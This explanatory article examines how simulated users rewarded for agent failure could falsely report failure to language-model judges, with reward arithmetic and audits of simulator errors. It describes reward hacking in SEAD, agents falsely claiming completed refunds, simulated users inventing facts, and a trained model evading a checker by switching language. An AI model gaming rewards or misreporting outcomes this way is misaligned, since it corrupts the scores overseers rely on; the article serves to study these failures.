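# Simulated users that falsely report task failure to outcome judges

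## Simulated users, agents and the judges that score them

A simulated user is a language model that plays a customer, a caller or another person who needs help, so that developers can train and test AI agents without recruiting people. The agent is a second language model that talks with the user and calls tools, which are small programs that look up an order, change a booking or switch a setting. Some developers reward the simulated user whenever the agent fails, to find the agent's weak points before real customers do. If a third language model, the judge, decides from the written conversation whether the agent failed, the simulated user can earn its reward by making a false failure report, which means writing that the task went wrong when it went right.

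Simulated users already influence which agents companies release. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes what it calls the field's default release test. Simulated users with assigned personas talk to each candidate agent, a language model scores the transcripts for a few cents each, and the developer promotes the higher-scoring candidate. The same set-up is entering training. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) points to systems that put a simulated user inside reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. Wrong scores mislead the developer in both settings, and in training they also change the agent.

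### How one episode runs

An episode is one conversation, from the user's first message to the score. In an invented example from an online shop, the task's author writes private instructions before the episode starts for a simulated user who received a kettle last week in order 4471 and wants to return it for a refund to the original card. The author also fills a database with customers, orders and payment methods. These records, which the tools read and change, are the environment state. Finally, the author writes down the goal state, the environment state in which a correct episode should end. Here, order 4471 should have the status "return requested", with the kettle as the item and the original card as the refund destination.

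The agent has the shop's policy and a list of tools, but not the instructions or the goal state, so it must get the rest by asking. The customer writes that they would like to return a kettle. The agent asks for the order number, looks up the order, sees that it has arrived, and asks the customer to confirm the item and the card. Once the customer confirms, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the kettle and the original card. The tool updates the order record and sends the new version to the agent, which tells the customer that the return is registered and the money will go to the card. In an ordinary run, the customer then says thanks and writes a stop marker, which ends the conversation and starts the scoring.

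The design comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. Its retail half has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and its return tool takes the same three inputs as the one in the kettle example. The benchmark also has instructions like the one about the card. When an instruction left the payment method open, the simulated user could answer differently from one run to the next, which changed the final database. So Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each allowed only one outcome, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions.

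Each participant sees a different part of the episode:

| | Private instructions | Conversation | Tool log | Environment state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | yes | yes | usually not | no |
| Agent | no | yes | yes | only through its tools |
| Outcome judge | sometimes | yes | sometimes | rarely |
| State check | no | no | no | yes, with the goal state |

The important cell is the one for the user and the tool log, which records each tool call and what the tool returned. In τ-bench, the user model sees its own instructions and the messages, but not what passes between the agent and the tools. The kettle customer therefore learns about the return only from the agent's message and cannot look up the order.

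One exception is *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, which added a telecom domain where the user has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading the phone's status and half for changing it. That user can check whether mobile data works again after the agent's help, but it still does not see the agent's tool calls.

### Two ways to score an episode

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the record of what happened during an attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. One of the two scoring methods starts from the transcript and the other from the outcome.

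An outcome judge is a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether the task succeeded. Judges differ a good deal in how much evidence they get. Bodhwani and colleagues used one scoring prompt that supplied the full transcript, with the tool calls and the customer's goal, and another that left out the tool calls and the goal and asked how the conversation felt to the shopper. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of bias in judges, covers judges that can run their own database queries before they rule. Developers like outcome judges because many tasks, such as answering a question, have several acceptable results, and nobody has to list them all in advance. However, Anthropic notes that model-based graders can give different verdicts on the same material and need calibration against human graders.

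A state check is a program that compares the final environment state with the goal state. In the kettle example, it checks the status, item and card on order 4471. It does not use the customer's opinion of the service, and it gives the same answer every time. τ-bench scores its episodes mainly this way. However, a state check rejects any good result that the task's author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

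Developers can combine state checks with language model graders. In the guide's example of a refund task, a state check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, while a language model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Each method is used for what it can assess, but problems arise when the language model also has to determine whether the refund was processed.

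### Why developers want difficult users

By default, language models playing customers are usually easier for agents to serve than people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks against the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote a short message in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0%. Simulated users also tended to give names, emails and order numbers all at once, and complained less when the agent made a mistake. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for more reliable user simulation, uses the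 term "illusory success" for a task that the agent completes with a simulator that broke its own rules, for instance by revealing key information early or by giving in whenever the agent struggled.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimate agents' performance on moderately difficult retail tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. It also found that changing the model that simulates the user can move an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Still, the usual worry is that agents look better in simulation than they are.

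One remedy is to write difficult behaviour by hand. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users who ask for services the agent cannot provide, wander off the subject, lose patience or send half-finished messages. These users still had to convey everything the agent needed. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) includes a prompt for designing adversarial tasks, which gives the example of a customer with two phone lines who mentions only "my phone", so the agent has to ask which one.

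The other remedy is to use an algorithm to look for the difficulty. Developers train, select or prompt an adversarial simulated user to make the agent fail. A failure-finding reward is one that this user earns when the agent receives a failing score. If S is the score, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the simplest failure-finding reward is 1 − S.

Working versions add a second term to keep the user reasonable. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, score a user's tactics by the share of sub-tasks that the agent completes, with a minus sign in front, and subtract a penalty if the user's conduct was invalid:

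R = −(1/m) Σ Sⱼ − β(1 − C)

Here m is the number of sub-tasks and Sⱼ is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j. C is 1 if the user gave all the required information and behaved plausibly, and 0 otherwise. The weight β was 5 in the main experiments, so the penalty for an invalid conversation was far larger than the maximum reward for agent failure. The reward guides a search over written instructions for the user model and does not retrain the model. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the chance that an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would succeed in all four attempts fell from 32% with a standard user to 10% with a user following the optimized instructions. For Kimi K2.6 it fell from 32% to zero.

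Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, retrain the user model for persuasion, negotiation and emotional support, where the agent tries to change the user's state of mind. The user model's reward is higher when the agent makes less progress. It also includes a term for reacting rationally, because the agent learns nothing from a user that rejects everything.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue against giving the user such a reward in *SEAD*, which trained agents at the Chinese delivery company Meituan to make sales calls to restaurants. A call succeeded if the simulated owner agreed at the end, and they argue that this lets the user model "arbitrarily control outcomes", whatever the quality of the agent. They left the model that speaks as the owner untrained and applied the adversarial pressure to a separate component, which picks how cooperative, trusting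 or annoyed the owner is at the start.

### The false failure report

Suppose the kettle customer now has a failure-finding reward of 1 − S. As before, the agent calls the return tool correctly and the order record changes. But instead of thanking the agent, the customer writes that there has been no return or refund and that it has wasted its time, then ends the conversation. The state check finds order 4471 in the goal state, so S is 1 and the customer's reward is 0. An outcome judge that sees only the conversation has just the agent's assurance and the customer's denial to go on. If it accepts the denial, S is 0 and the customer's reward is 1.

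A false failure report is a simulated user's statement that the task failed, or that help never came, when the environment state shows otherwise. A false failure verdict is a judge's score of "failed" for an episode in which the agent did the task correctly. Either can occur without the other. A judge may recognize that a report is false, and judges also fail correct episodes in which the user made no false report. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared two customer-service agents on τ-bench whose database scores differed by nine points, and found a judge that ranked them in the opposite order because it marked one down for a procedural habit that the database score does not measure.

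The definition does not include motive, because nobody can determine it from a transcript. A report is false if it makes a claim about the outcome that the record contradicts. A customer who writes that nothing was done is right if the agent never called the tool. A customer can also be rude, impatient or unhappy with a correct refusal without contradicting the order record. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, wrote "This is ridiculous" when the agent would not waive a fee. Honest people can also disagree with the score. Participants in the study judged 33% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as successes to be failures or only partial successes, and some of those judgements may well be better measures of success than the goal state. Claims that can be checked against the record, such as "you never registered my return", are therefore better candidates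 for false reports than expressions of dissatisfaction, such as "I am not satisfied with this".

Simulated users also say untrue things that no reward encouraged. Jain and Sandhu quote one that said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never called the tool to do so, and another that cheered because a picture message had gone through, when the last check had returned a failure. Both errors made the episode look better than it was, but others make it look worse. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, some simulated callers get stuck in a loop and ask again for things the agent has already done. Such an error can meet the definition of a false failure report, and in a single episode it may do the same damage as one encouraged by a reward. But there is no reason to expect ordinary errors to become more common as training goes on, whereas a failure-finding reward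 gives the same credit to a false report that convinces the judge as to a real discovery.

In the reverse case, which Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the agent says it has finished the task but the environment state shows that it has not. One airline agent wrote that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database recorded neither. Such claims made up 45 to 48% of all agent failures in τ²-bench's retail and airline domains. A developer therefore cannot simply tell judges to disregard customers who deny receiving help. If the kettle agent had made up the return, the customer's final message would be an accurate complaint, but without the tool log the conversation could be word for word the same as the one in which the return was real.

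## What the false reports look like, and how often simulated users say untrue things

False failure reports take at least five forms, and different forms require different records to refute. The example dialogue here is invented.

### Five forms of false report

The simplest false report denies that the agent did anything. For example, the agent registers a return for order 4471, and the customer then writes, "You haven't set up any return for me." The order's status, now "return requested", and the tool log both show that this is false. Whether a complaint is false can depend on its exact wording. Under the retail policy that Barres and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench, a card refund for a cancelled order takes five to seven business days, so a customer who has just cancelled can truthfully write "I don't have my money" but not "you never cancelled it".

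A customer can also falsely deny having received information, for example by saying "Nobody told me where the refund is going" after the agent wrote that the money would go to the original card. A judge can catch this by checking the transcript, but not the order database, which holds no messages. If the agent named the wrong card, the transcript alone won't reveal the error, and someone has to look up the right one.

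Some tasks require the customer to do part of the work, so the customer can misreport the result. For example, a telecom agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode and check the status bar. The customer replies, "I've turned it off and there's still no signal," although the phone has full signal. Both the phone's state and the log of the customer's tool calls show that the claim is false. Whether such a report is false can depend on when the customer makes it. In a worked example from Barres and colleagues, the phone is in airplane mode and also has a badly seated SIM card, so the simulated user correctly reports that there is still no signal after turning airplane mode off. The phone gets full signal only when the user reseats the card, and the same report would be false from then on. A customer may also claim to have done something it skipped, in which case the phone really does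 have no signal, but the agent is not to blame. Either kind of untruth can change what the agent does next, unlike a denial at the very end.

Simulated users can also make correct work look wrong by restating the original request. The kettle customer confirms the item and the card, and the agent registers exactly that. The customer then writes, "I asked for a replacement, not a refund." Checking the order will not expose this, because the false claim is about what the customer asked for. The customer's private instructions and earlier messages both contradict it. A milder version contains no false statement. The customer asks again, "Hi, I'd like to return a kettle," as if nothing had happened, which implies that the agent has not helped. Real customers do change their minds, so a customer who asks, "Actually, could I have a replacement instead?" is making a new request without claiming anything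 about the old one, and this should not count as a false report.

Finally, the customer can end the conversation by declaring failure: "Nothing is fixed and I've wasted my evening. Goodbye." The final environment state shows that this is false, but the agent gets no chance to answer, so the transcript ends with the customer's claim. The τ²-bench user prompt tells the model to end the conversation by writing the stop marker once its goal is satisfied, and the model itself judges when that is. Some declared failures are real but caused by the customer. If a customer confirms a change and ends the conversation in the same message, the agent cannot make the change.

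### Untrue statements by users that nobody trained to deceive

Several audits have looked for mistakes by ordinary simulated users, which had no reward for making the agent fail. The audits count departures from the user's instructions, including untrue statements, but do not count false failure reports separately.

In UserProxyBench, Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the user. Seven user models each played 375 tasks in telecom, airline, retail and banking. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the user's private instructions into pass-or-fail criteria, nearly six on average, and later graded the conversations against them. The user broke at least one criterion in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4 mini as the user to 0.796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a difference of 15.2 points. Each user model played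 each task only once, so chance may account for a little of this difference. The choice of user model mattered less in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark for tool-using agents that consult a user, where GPT-5.5's scores with different user models had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on one measure and 1.4 on the other.

The 24.4% includes violations in which the user said nothing untrue. The most common violation, with 480 cases, was giving the agent information too early. One telecom customer, for example, opened with a correct name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Early disclosure hardly changed the agent's success rate, and in successful episodes it saved the agent about one tool call. In 134 cases, the user stopped too soon, gave up on the goal or accepted an outcome that their instructions ruled out, and the agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points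 lower.

UserProxyBench also contains real untruths, such as the user model Gemma 26B's false claim about turning off airplane mode and its unfounded cheer over a picture message. The agent got full reward in the airplane mode episode, but the same claim could hurt an agent in another episode by leading it to look for a fault elsewhere.

The grading also missed some lapses. In 658 telecom episodes, Jain and Sandhu compared the user's tool calls with the ones the task required. The user had skipped a required action in 54 episodes, and in 23 of those the language model grader had passed the user on every criterion.

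In an older audit, Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 τ²-bench conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The error rate was 40% in retail, 47% in airline and 16% in telecom.

| What the simulated user did wrong | Retail (50 conversations) | Airline (100) | Telecom (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules for taking turns or structuring messages | 11 | 19 | 0 |
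| Left out something the instructions required | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a fact | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Ended the conversation too early | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All errors | 20 | 47 | 8 |
| Critical errors, which prevented the agent from completing the task | 6 | 13 | 3 |

The critical error rate for telecom is 6% in the paper's text but zero in the caption of its error table. The 6% figure is correct, because the table lists 3 critical errors in 50 telecom conversations.

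In retail, invented facts such as a wrong payment method or order status were usually harmless because the agent could recover from them. Most critical retail errors came from leaving out a requirement or ending the conversation too early. One customer confirmed a change to an order and wrote the stop marker in the same message, which ended the conversation before the agent could make the change. All eight telecom errors involved users who announced a transfer to a human before the agent had arranged it.

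No telecom user in that audit invented a fact. Barres and colleagues credit the domain's design, which gives the user tools and lets it read the phone's actual state. This is plausible because a user who can look something up has less need to invent it. But the Gemma episodes come from the same domain, so tools do not rule out invented results.

The retail figure of 2 invented facts in 50 conversations is low compared with a newer measurement. *ARGUS* tested the standard τ²-bench user on a corrected version of the retail tasks, using open-weight models. Its grader found invented details in 16.1% of conversations. In 8.0%, the user confirmed something wrong or unestablished, such as a bad guess by the agent. In 3.7%, the user failed to cooperate truthfully, for instance by pretending not to know something in its instructions. Of all the errors in these audits, this last kind is closest to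 an untruth that works against the agent.

The gap between 4% and 16.1% is probably due in part to different user models, and the grader may also contribute. *ARGUS* used a large Qwen3 model as its grader. On invented details, Qwen3's verdicts scored 0.81 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 with the same grading prompts. *ARGUS* also found that between 48.1% and 60.6% of successes with existing kinds of simulator involved some violation by the simulated user, at least about twice the UserProxyBench figure.

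The most elaborate inventions come from a test of whether agents leak private data, run jointly by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking task in which an agent wrote that it could not find the confirmed reservation and asked the simulated user for the details. The user replied that it could see the booking and made up a confirmation number, flight numbers, times and a price. The agent then carried on as if the booking existed. In another run, the user claimed that its personal information should already be "in the system" and added a travelling companion who was not in the scenario. In a third, it ended the conversation by saying that it would book the flight itself.

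Baek and colleagues don't report how often these inventions occurred. They were more common in early versions of the experiment, and giving the user model more information about its situation generally reduced them.

In about 5% of the Singapore institute's runs, the user model started acting as the assistant. In one of these runs, the agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting and emailed the attendees, and the user replied by offering to do both and asking where the notes were. This was probably role confusion, though it resembles the tactic of restating a request to make finished work look undone. The agent pointed out that it had already finished. Conversations like this generally recovered after a few turns, with no apparent effect on the agent's scores.

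### Telling gaming from error

Many of the untruths in these audits helped the agent or did not affect its score. They show that simulated users make claims without grounds, but not that simulated users lie to make agents fail, and none of these users was rewarded for doing so.

A simulated user may make every agent fail by mistake. *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of simulated users as training environments, describes an example from PersuadeGym, where an agent earns reward by changing a simulated user's opinion. Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play the user but refused on all 672 turns. The environment replaced each missing answer with a fixed sentence and left the opinion unchanged, so every agent scored zero. Claude Sonnet 5 played the part normally when given the same input.

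Better evidence of gaming would be a rate of false failure reports that rises as a developer optimizes the user to make the agent fail, since a judge that believes such reports turns them into reward. To measure this, the developer would keep the agent and the tasks fixed and save copies of the user at several stages of optimization. A state check would run on every episode, but its result would stay out of the user's reward. The quantity to follow is

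f = (correct episodes with a false failure report) / (all correct episodes)

where "correct" means that the episode passed the state check. Dividing by the correct episodes matters because a more effective adversary also causes more real failures, which leaves fewer episodes in which a report of failure could be false. Suppose that before optimization 800 of 1,000 episodes are correct and 16 of those contain a false report, so f is 2%. Afterwards only 200 are correct, and 12 of those contain one. The number of false reports has fallen, but f has tripled to 6%.

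Optimization could also raise f simply by making a model more careless with facts. In that case, false reports of success should become more common too, whereas gaming should mainly increase false reports of failure. The developer could also optimize a second user for just as long, but base its reward on the state check. False denials would not increase that user's reward, so if f rose only for the user rewarded by the judge, the reward would be the likely cause.

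The closest published comparison is by Sharma and colleagues, who measured how often ordinary and optimized users followed the rules of conduct on the first attempt. On τ-bench's retail tasks, optimized users followed the rules slightly more often than ordinary users with all three agents (90% vs. 86%, 92% vs. 90%, and 100% vs. 96%). On the airline tasks, they followed the rules less often with two of the three agents (94% vs. 98% and 92% vs. 100%). Making users much harder to serve did not make them break the rules much more often, at least when the optimization also penalized rule-breaking.

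However, none of those rules checks the user's claims about the outcome against the order record. The optimization also used scores computed from the environment state, so a false denial earned no credit. Users whose reward comes from a judge may behave differently.

The simulator's private list of sub-goals would help with that experiment. Before each message, the simulator updates the list, marking every sub-goal as, for example, in progress, completed or failed, based on the conversation so far. If the list marked the kettle return as completed and the user's next message denied that any return exists, an honest misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation than if the developer had only the message.

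## Why a reward for finding failures pays for false ones

A simulated user with a failure-finding reward earns 1 whenever the agent receives a failing score. When an outcome judge does the scoring, this can happen because the agent really failed or because the judge failed an agent that had succeeded. Let p be the chance that the agent really fails with a given user, and b the chance that the judge fails an episode the agent got right. If the judge also catches every real failure, the user's expected reward is

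E = p + (1 − p) × b

The developer wants to reward the simulated user for p. The other term is the chance of a false failure verdict, and it adds just as much to the user's reward.

### What a lie is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop's agent fails 10% of the time with a plain user, who states the request and answers questions. It fails 25% of the time with a user who probes for real weaknesses, for example by switching the refund card halfway through the conversation. A third user lies, writing in the last message that no return exists, whatever the agent did. The judge accepts that message in 60% of the episodes where the agent succeeded.

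| Simulated user | Real failures | False failure verdicts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, honest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Probing, honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Plain, lying | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Probing, lying | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.70 |

The plain liar earns 0.64 and the honest prober earns 0.25, although 54 of every 64 failures credited to the liar never happened. Lying earns more than honest probing when 0.10 + 0.90b is greater than 0.25, or when the judge believes the lie more than one time in six.

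A rate of one in six is not hard to reach. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring in reinforcement learning, cites a language model that rejected 16.2% of correct answers to maths problems, even though no customer had complained about them. That figure is only a guide to scale, since mistakes made without a complaint reward honest users too.

The gain from lying, (1 − p)b, grows as the agent improves, because there are more successes that the user can falsely report as failures. The lie in the example adds 0.30 to the plain user's reward when the agent fails half the time, and 0.59 when it fails 2% of the time.

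Lying also reduces what a user gains from honest probing. Probing raises an honest user's reward by 0.15 but a lying user's by only 0.06, because the lie would have turned most of those episodes into failures anyway. In general, each extra real failure is worth 1 − b to a user who always lies, so the better the lie works, the less reason the user has to probe, which is the job the developer built it for.

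A simulated user can report false failures without identifying which reports are false. It usually cannot see the order record, so it would have to infer from the agent's messages whether a complaint was fair. It can skip that step by complaining every time. Its complaints are then false whenever the agent succeeded, but this reward does not penalize false complaints.

### How optimization arrives at the lie

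In gradient training, the developer has the user model play the same task several times, then adjusts the model to make the replies from higher-reward conversations more likely. Suppose the agent succeeds in all eight conversations, but in one of them the user model happens to deny it and the judge believes the denial. That conversation gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, for an average of 0.125. A common update rule subtracts the average from each reward, so the conversation with the denial gets +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. Nobody has to suggest the lie to the model, because even if it denies success in only 2% of successful conversations, about 15% of such groups of eight will contain at least one denial.

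A simulated user rewarded for finding failures gets an unearned reward whenever the judge wrongly records one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built unearned rewards into an arithmetic checker. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by a made-up result. By Gupta and Joshi's account, its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

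Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the rewarded habit appeared before training and whether it tended to go with correct answers. Rare habits that went with wrong answers faded, while those that went with correct answers grew because the model learned them alongside the real skill. If this carries over to simulated users, false complaints are in the second group. Customers naturally complain when an agent has failed, so every real failure the simulated user finds also reinforces complaining. The simulated user would probably still find some real failures but stop getting better at finding them.

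Gupta and Joshi also review cases in which nobody planted the flaw. When a language model judge scored a model's maths answers as right or wrong, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The habit was established within about 170 training steps. But training does not always lead models to exploit a flaw. In one experiment, the trained models exploited six of eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Training on the arithmetic task also did not establish the use of a trigger that worked only half the time. However, honest arithmetic eventually earned the reward about 90% of the time in that task, compared with 25% for honest probing in the kettle example.

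A prompt search over the user's instructions, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues, can also find the lie. For each task, they search separately for the worst valid conversation the agent can face, keeping the agent, the environment and the number of trial conversations fixed. If their scores came from a judge instead of the environment state, the instruction "say at the end that nothing was done" would be a strong candidate on almost every task. A search could find it early because it is short and requires no knowledge of the agent's weaknesses.

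Instead of optimizing a simulated user, a developer can try many user models or personas and keep the one with which the agent fails most. This selects for false reports too. If one candidate in 20 habitually denies help it received, a pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one such candidate. At the rates in the example, that candidate would report more failures than any honest prober.

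The refusing user in *MIMESIS* shows that such a ranking can go badly wrong even when no user lies. Claude Opus 5 declined to play the person to be persuaded, and all five agents scored 0.00. The same agents scored between 45 and 69 with GPT-5.6 as the user. A developer ranking users by agent failure would have put Claude Opus 5 first, ahead of users who had considered the arguments. *MIMESIS* counts the zeros as failures of the simulator, which refused again in all five repeat requests.

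Other systems revise the simulated user while the agent is training. In *EAU* (2026), a supervising model reads past conversations and training statistics, then edits the user simulator and the environment. *EAU* lists unreliable rewards from simulated users among the problems it has to solve. Such a supervising model could detect that a simulated user denies finished work and correct it. But if its goal were to raise the failure rate scored by a judge, keeping the denials would serve that goal, as it would in a prompt search.

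### SEAD, where the user decided the outcome

The closest documented case is SEAD, in which Dai and colleagues trained agents to sell a promotion to restaurant owners by phone. SEAD has no separate judge. The agent earns 1 if the simulated owner agrees, and 0 if the owner refuses or the call ends at the 15-turn limit. An owner who turns down an excellent pitch always produces a failing score, so b is 1. An adversarial owner would therefore get no extra reward for finding a real weakness in the agent, because refusing a good pitch earns as much as refusing a bad one.

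Dai and colleagues tested their argument against training the owner model. In one version of SEAD, they trained the owner model as the agent's adversary and let it choose its own starting mood. They compared this with a version that kept the owner model fixed, and with the complete system, which also controls the starting moods.

| Version of SEAD | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| Owner model trained as an adversary | 35.2% |
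| Fixed owner model, no control of starting moods | 47.7% |
| Complete system | 52.0% |

Dai and colleagues call the first result "catastrophic reward hacking". The trained owner behaved in extreme ways, agreeing or hanging up arbitrarily. GPT-5.1 rated its humanness at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the owner in the complete system. The agent's accuracy in estimating how cooperative, emotional and trusting the owner was came to only 0.156, compared with 0.450 with the fixed owner, as one would expect if the owner's replies no longer depended much on its state.

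The same 14-billion-parameter model completed 38.7% of calls before any training, so adversarial training left it worse than it started, at 35.2%. That lower figure partly reflects arbitrary hang-ups if the trained owner was used in the evaluation calls, but if the original owner was used, the agent had learned to handle calls worse.

Dai and colleagues write that a trained owner would force success rates towards 50%. This suggests that its reward peaked at an even split between success and failure, so it was probably not rewarded purely for finding failures. That would explain why it sometimes agreed for no reason and sometimes hung up for no reason.

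In the complete system, one component sets the owner's starting mood by choosing from 120 combinations of cooperation, emotion and trust. It favours combinations with which the agent has been succeeding about half the time, using a sampling weight of 1 − |c − 0.5|, where c is the agent's success rate with that combination. The fixed owner model then reacts to the agent, and the component cannot interfere. This removes the incentive to hang up on a good pitch. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen calls are informative, because an owner who agreed at random half the time would receive the highest weight.

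SEAD is good evidence that a trained user will exploit control over the score, but weaker evidence that it will falsely report failure. An owner who refuses an offer has said nothing false, and no record could show that the owner should have agreed. The owner also didn't have to convince anyone, whereas a user facing a judge must make its story believable. No published experiment appears to have shown a trained user learning to make false failure reports to an outcome judge.

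### What false verdicts do to the agent

When the agent is also in training, the same verdicts decide which of its habits grow. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the kettle return. Six are correct and two are real failures, but the judge believes the customer's denial in three of the correct ones. The judge therefore gives three attempts a score of 1 and five a score of 0, for an average of 0.375. Under an update that subtracts the average, which is the rule Dai and colleagues give for SEAD's agent, the attempts receive these weights:

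| Attempt | Number | Weight from the judge's scores | Weight from true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the judge passed it | 3 | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| Correct, but the judge failed it | 3 | −0.375 | +0.25 |
| Really failed | 2 | −0.375 | −0.75 |

A positive weight makes the agent's messages and tool calls in that attempt more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. The three wrongly failed attempts receive −0.375, the same weight as the attempts in which the agent never registered the return. With true scores they would have received +0.25. The real failures also receive a smaller penalty, −0.375 instead of −0.75, because the false verdicts lower the average score.

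Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Even with this division, the wrongly failed attempts receive a weight of −0.77 instead of +0.58.

The update still favours correct work on average. The six correct attempts have a mean weight of +0.125 and the two failures −0.375, a gap of 0.5. With true scores the gap would be 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a smaller gap does over a whole training run. Their key quantity is

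J = 1 − (share of correct attempts scored as failures) − (share of failed attempts scored as correct)

In the example, J is 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. In their mathematical model, the agent improves whenever J is above zero, but more slowly as J gets smaller. It stops improving when J is zero and gets steadily worse when J is below zero.

A user who complains every time can push J to zero if the judge sees only the conversation. Suppose one agent registered the return and another only claimed to. Both can write the same confirmation, and the user then denies both in the same words. The judge can't tell the conversations apart, so it fails both at the same rate, say 60%. It then fails 60% of the correct attempts and passes 40% of the false ones, so J is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. (This drops the earlier assumption that the judge catches every real failure.) The agent gets no signal that calling the return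 tool is better than pretending to. Such false claims of success made up nearly half of the agent failures that Advani counted.

Rad and colleagues also found that wrongly failing correct attempts does the most damage late in training. With true scores, the share of bad attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any constant rate of wrongly failed attempts, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth then requires total training time to grow about 100-fold, rather than 10-fold. Once an agent rarely fails, nearly all of its failing scores are false. If the judge fails 60% of correct attempts and the agent really fails 5% of the time, 92% of the failing scores are wrong.

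### Evidence from wrongly rejected answers

For the agent, a false failure verdict is a wrongly rejected answer. Several recent studies have examined such rejections, but their evidence comes from maths and code, and none of them trained an agent in conversations with simulated users. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no training studies of checkers for agentic tasks.

A checker can often reject correct answers even when it is a program. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 answers to maths problems that a widely used checker had rejected, and had two language models recheck them. Both models marked 38.5% of the answers as correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found that the models were wrong about only one. The checker had usually rejected the correct answers because of harmless differences in wording, formatting or notation.

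Xu and colleagues then followed the errors through GRPO training with eight attempts per problem. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of attempts at each step. In early training it found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, though the true figure was 35%. The 15-point gap matters because when every attempt at a problem scores zero, the group's average is also zero, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The refusing user in *MIMESIS* would have had this effect on every persuasion task.

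Failing correct attempts does the most harm on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed. If the judge fails 60% of correct attempts at random, it has only a 5% chance of failing all eight attempts in a group where six are correct, but a 60% chance where one is correct. The agent would then lose the rare successes that could show it how to do something new.

To correct the scores, Xu and colleagues added a small language model that re-examined the answers the checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the final score rose from 51.82 to 54.46. The gain is modest considering the checker had been wrong about a fifth of all attempts, and it fits the theory that such errors slow learning more than they misdirect it.

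The loss was larger in Rad and colleagues' experiments on Python programming, where they flipped scores at random. With J at 0.3 and most of the errors being wrong rejections, the model ended at 16.0, compared with 20.8 with clean scores. Their theory predicts that the noisy run would catch up with enough training, but these runs had a fixed length, as real ones do. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing only 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

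But the errors a lying customer causes are unlikely to be random. The customer may lie more after certain kinds of message, and the judge may accept some lies more often than others. Egashira and colleagues tested non-random rejections by failing correct answers that used a common way of formatting equations. The model first abandoned the format, then learned the arithmetic, and ended up performing about as well as with a correct checker. In a harsher test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Almost every correct answer failed until one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

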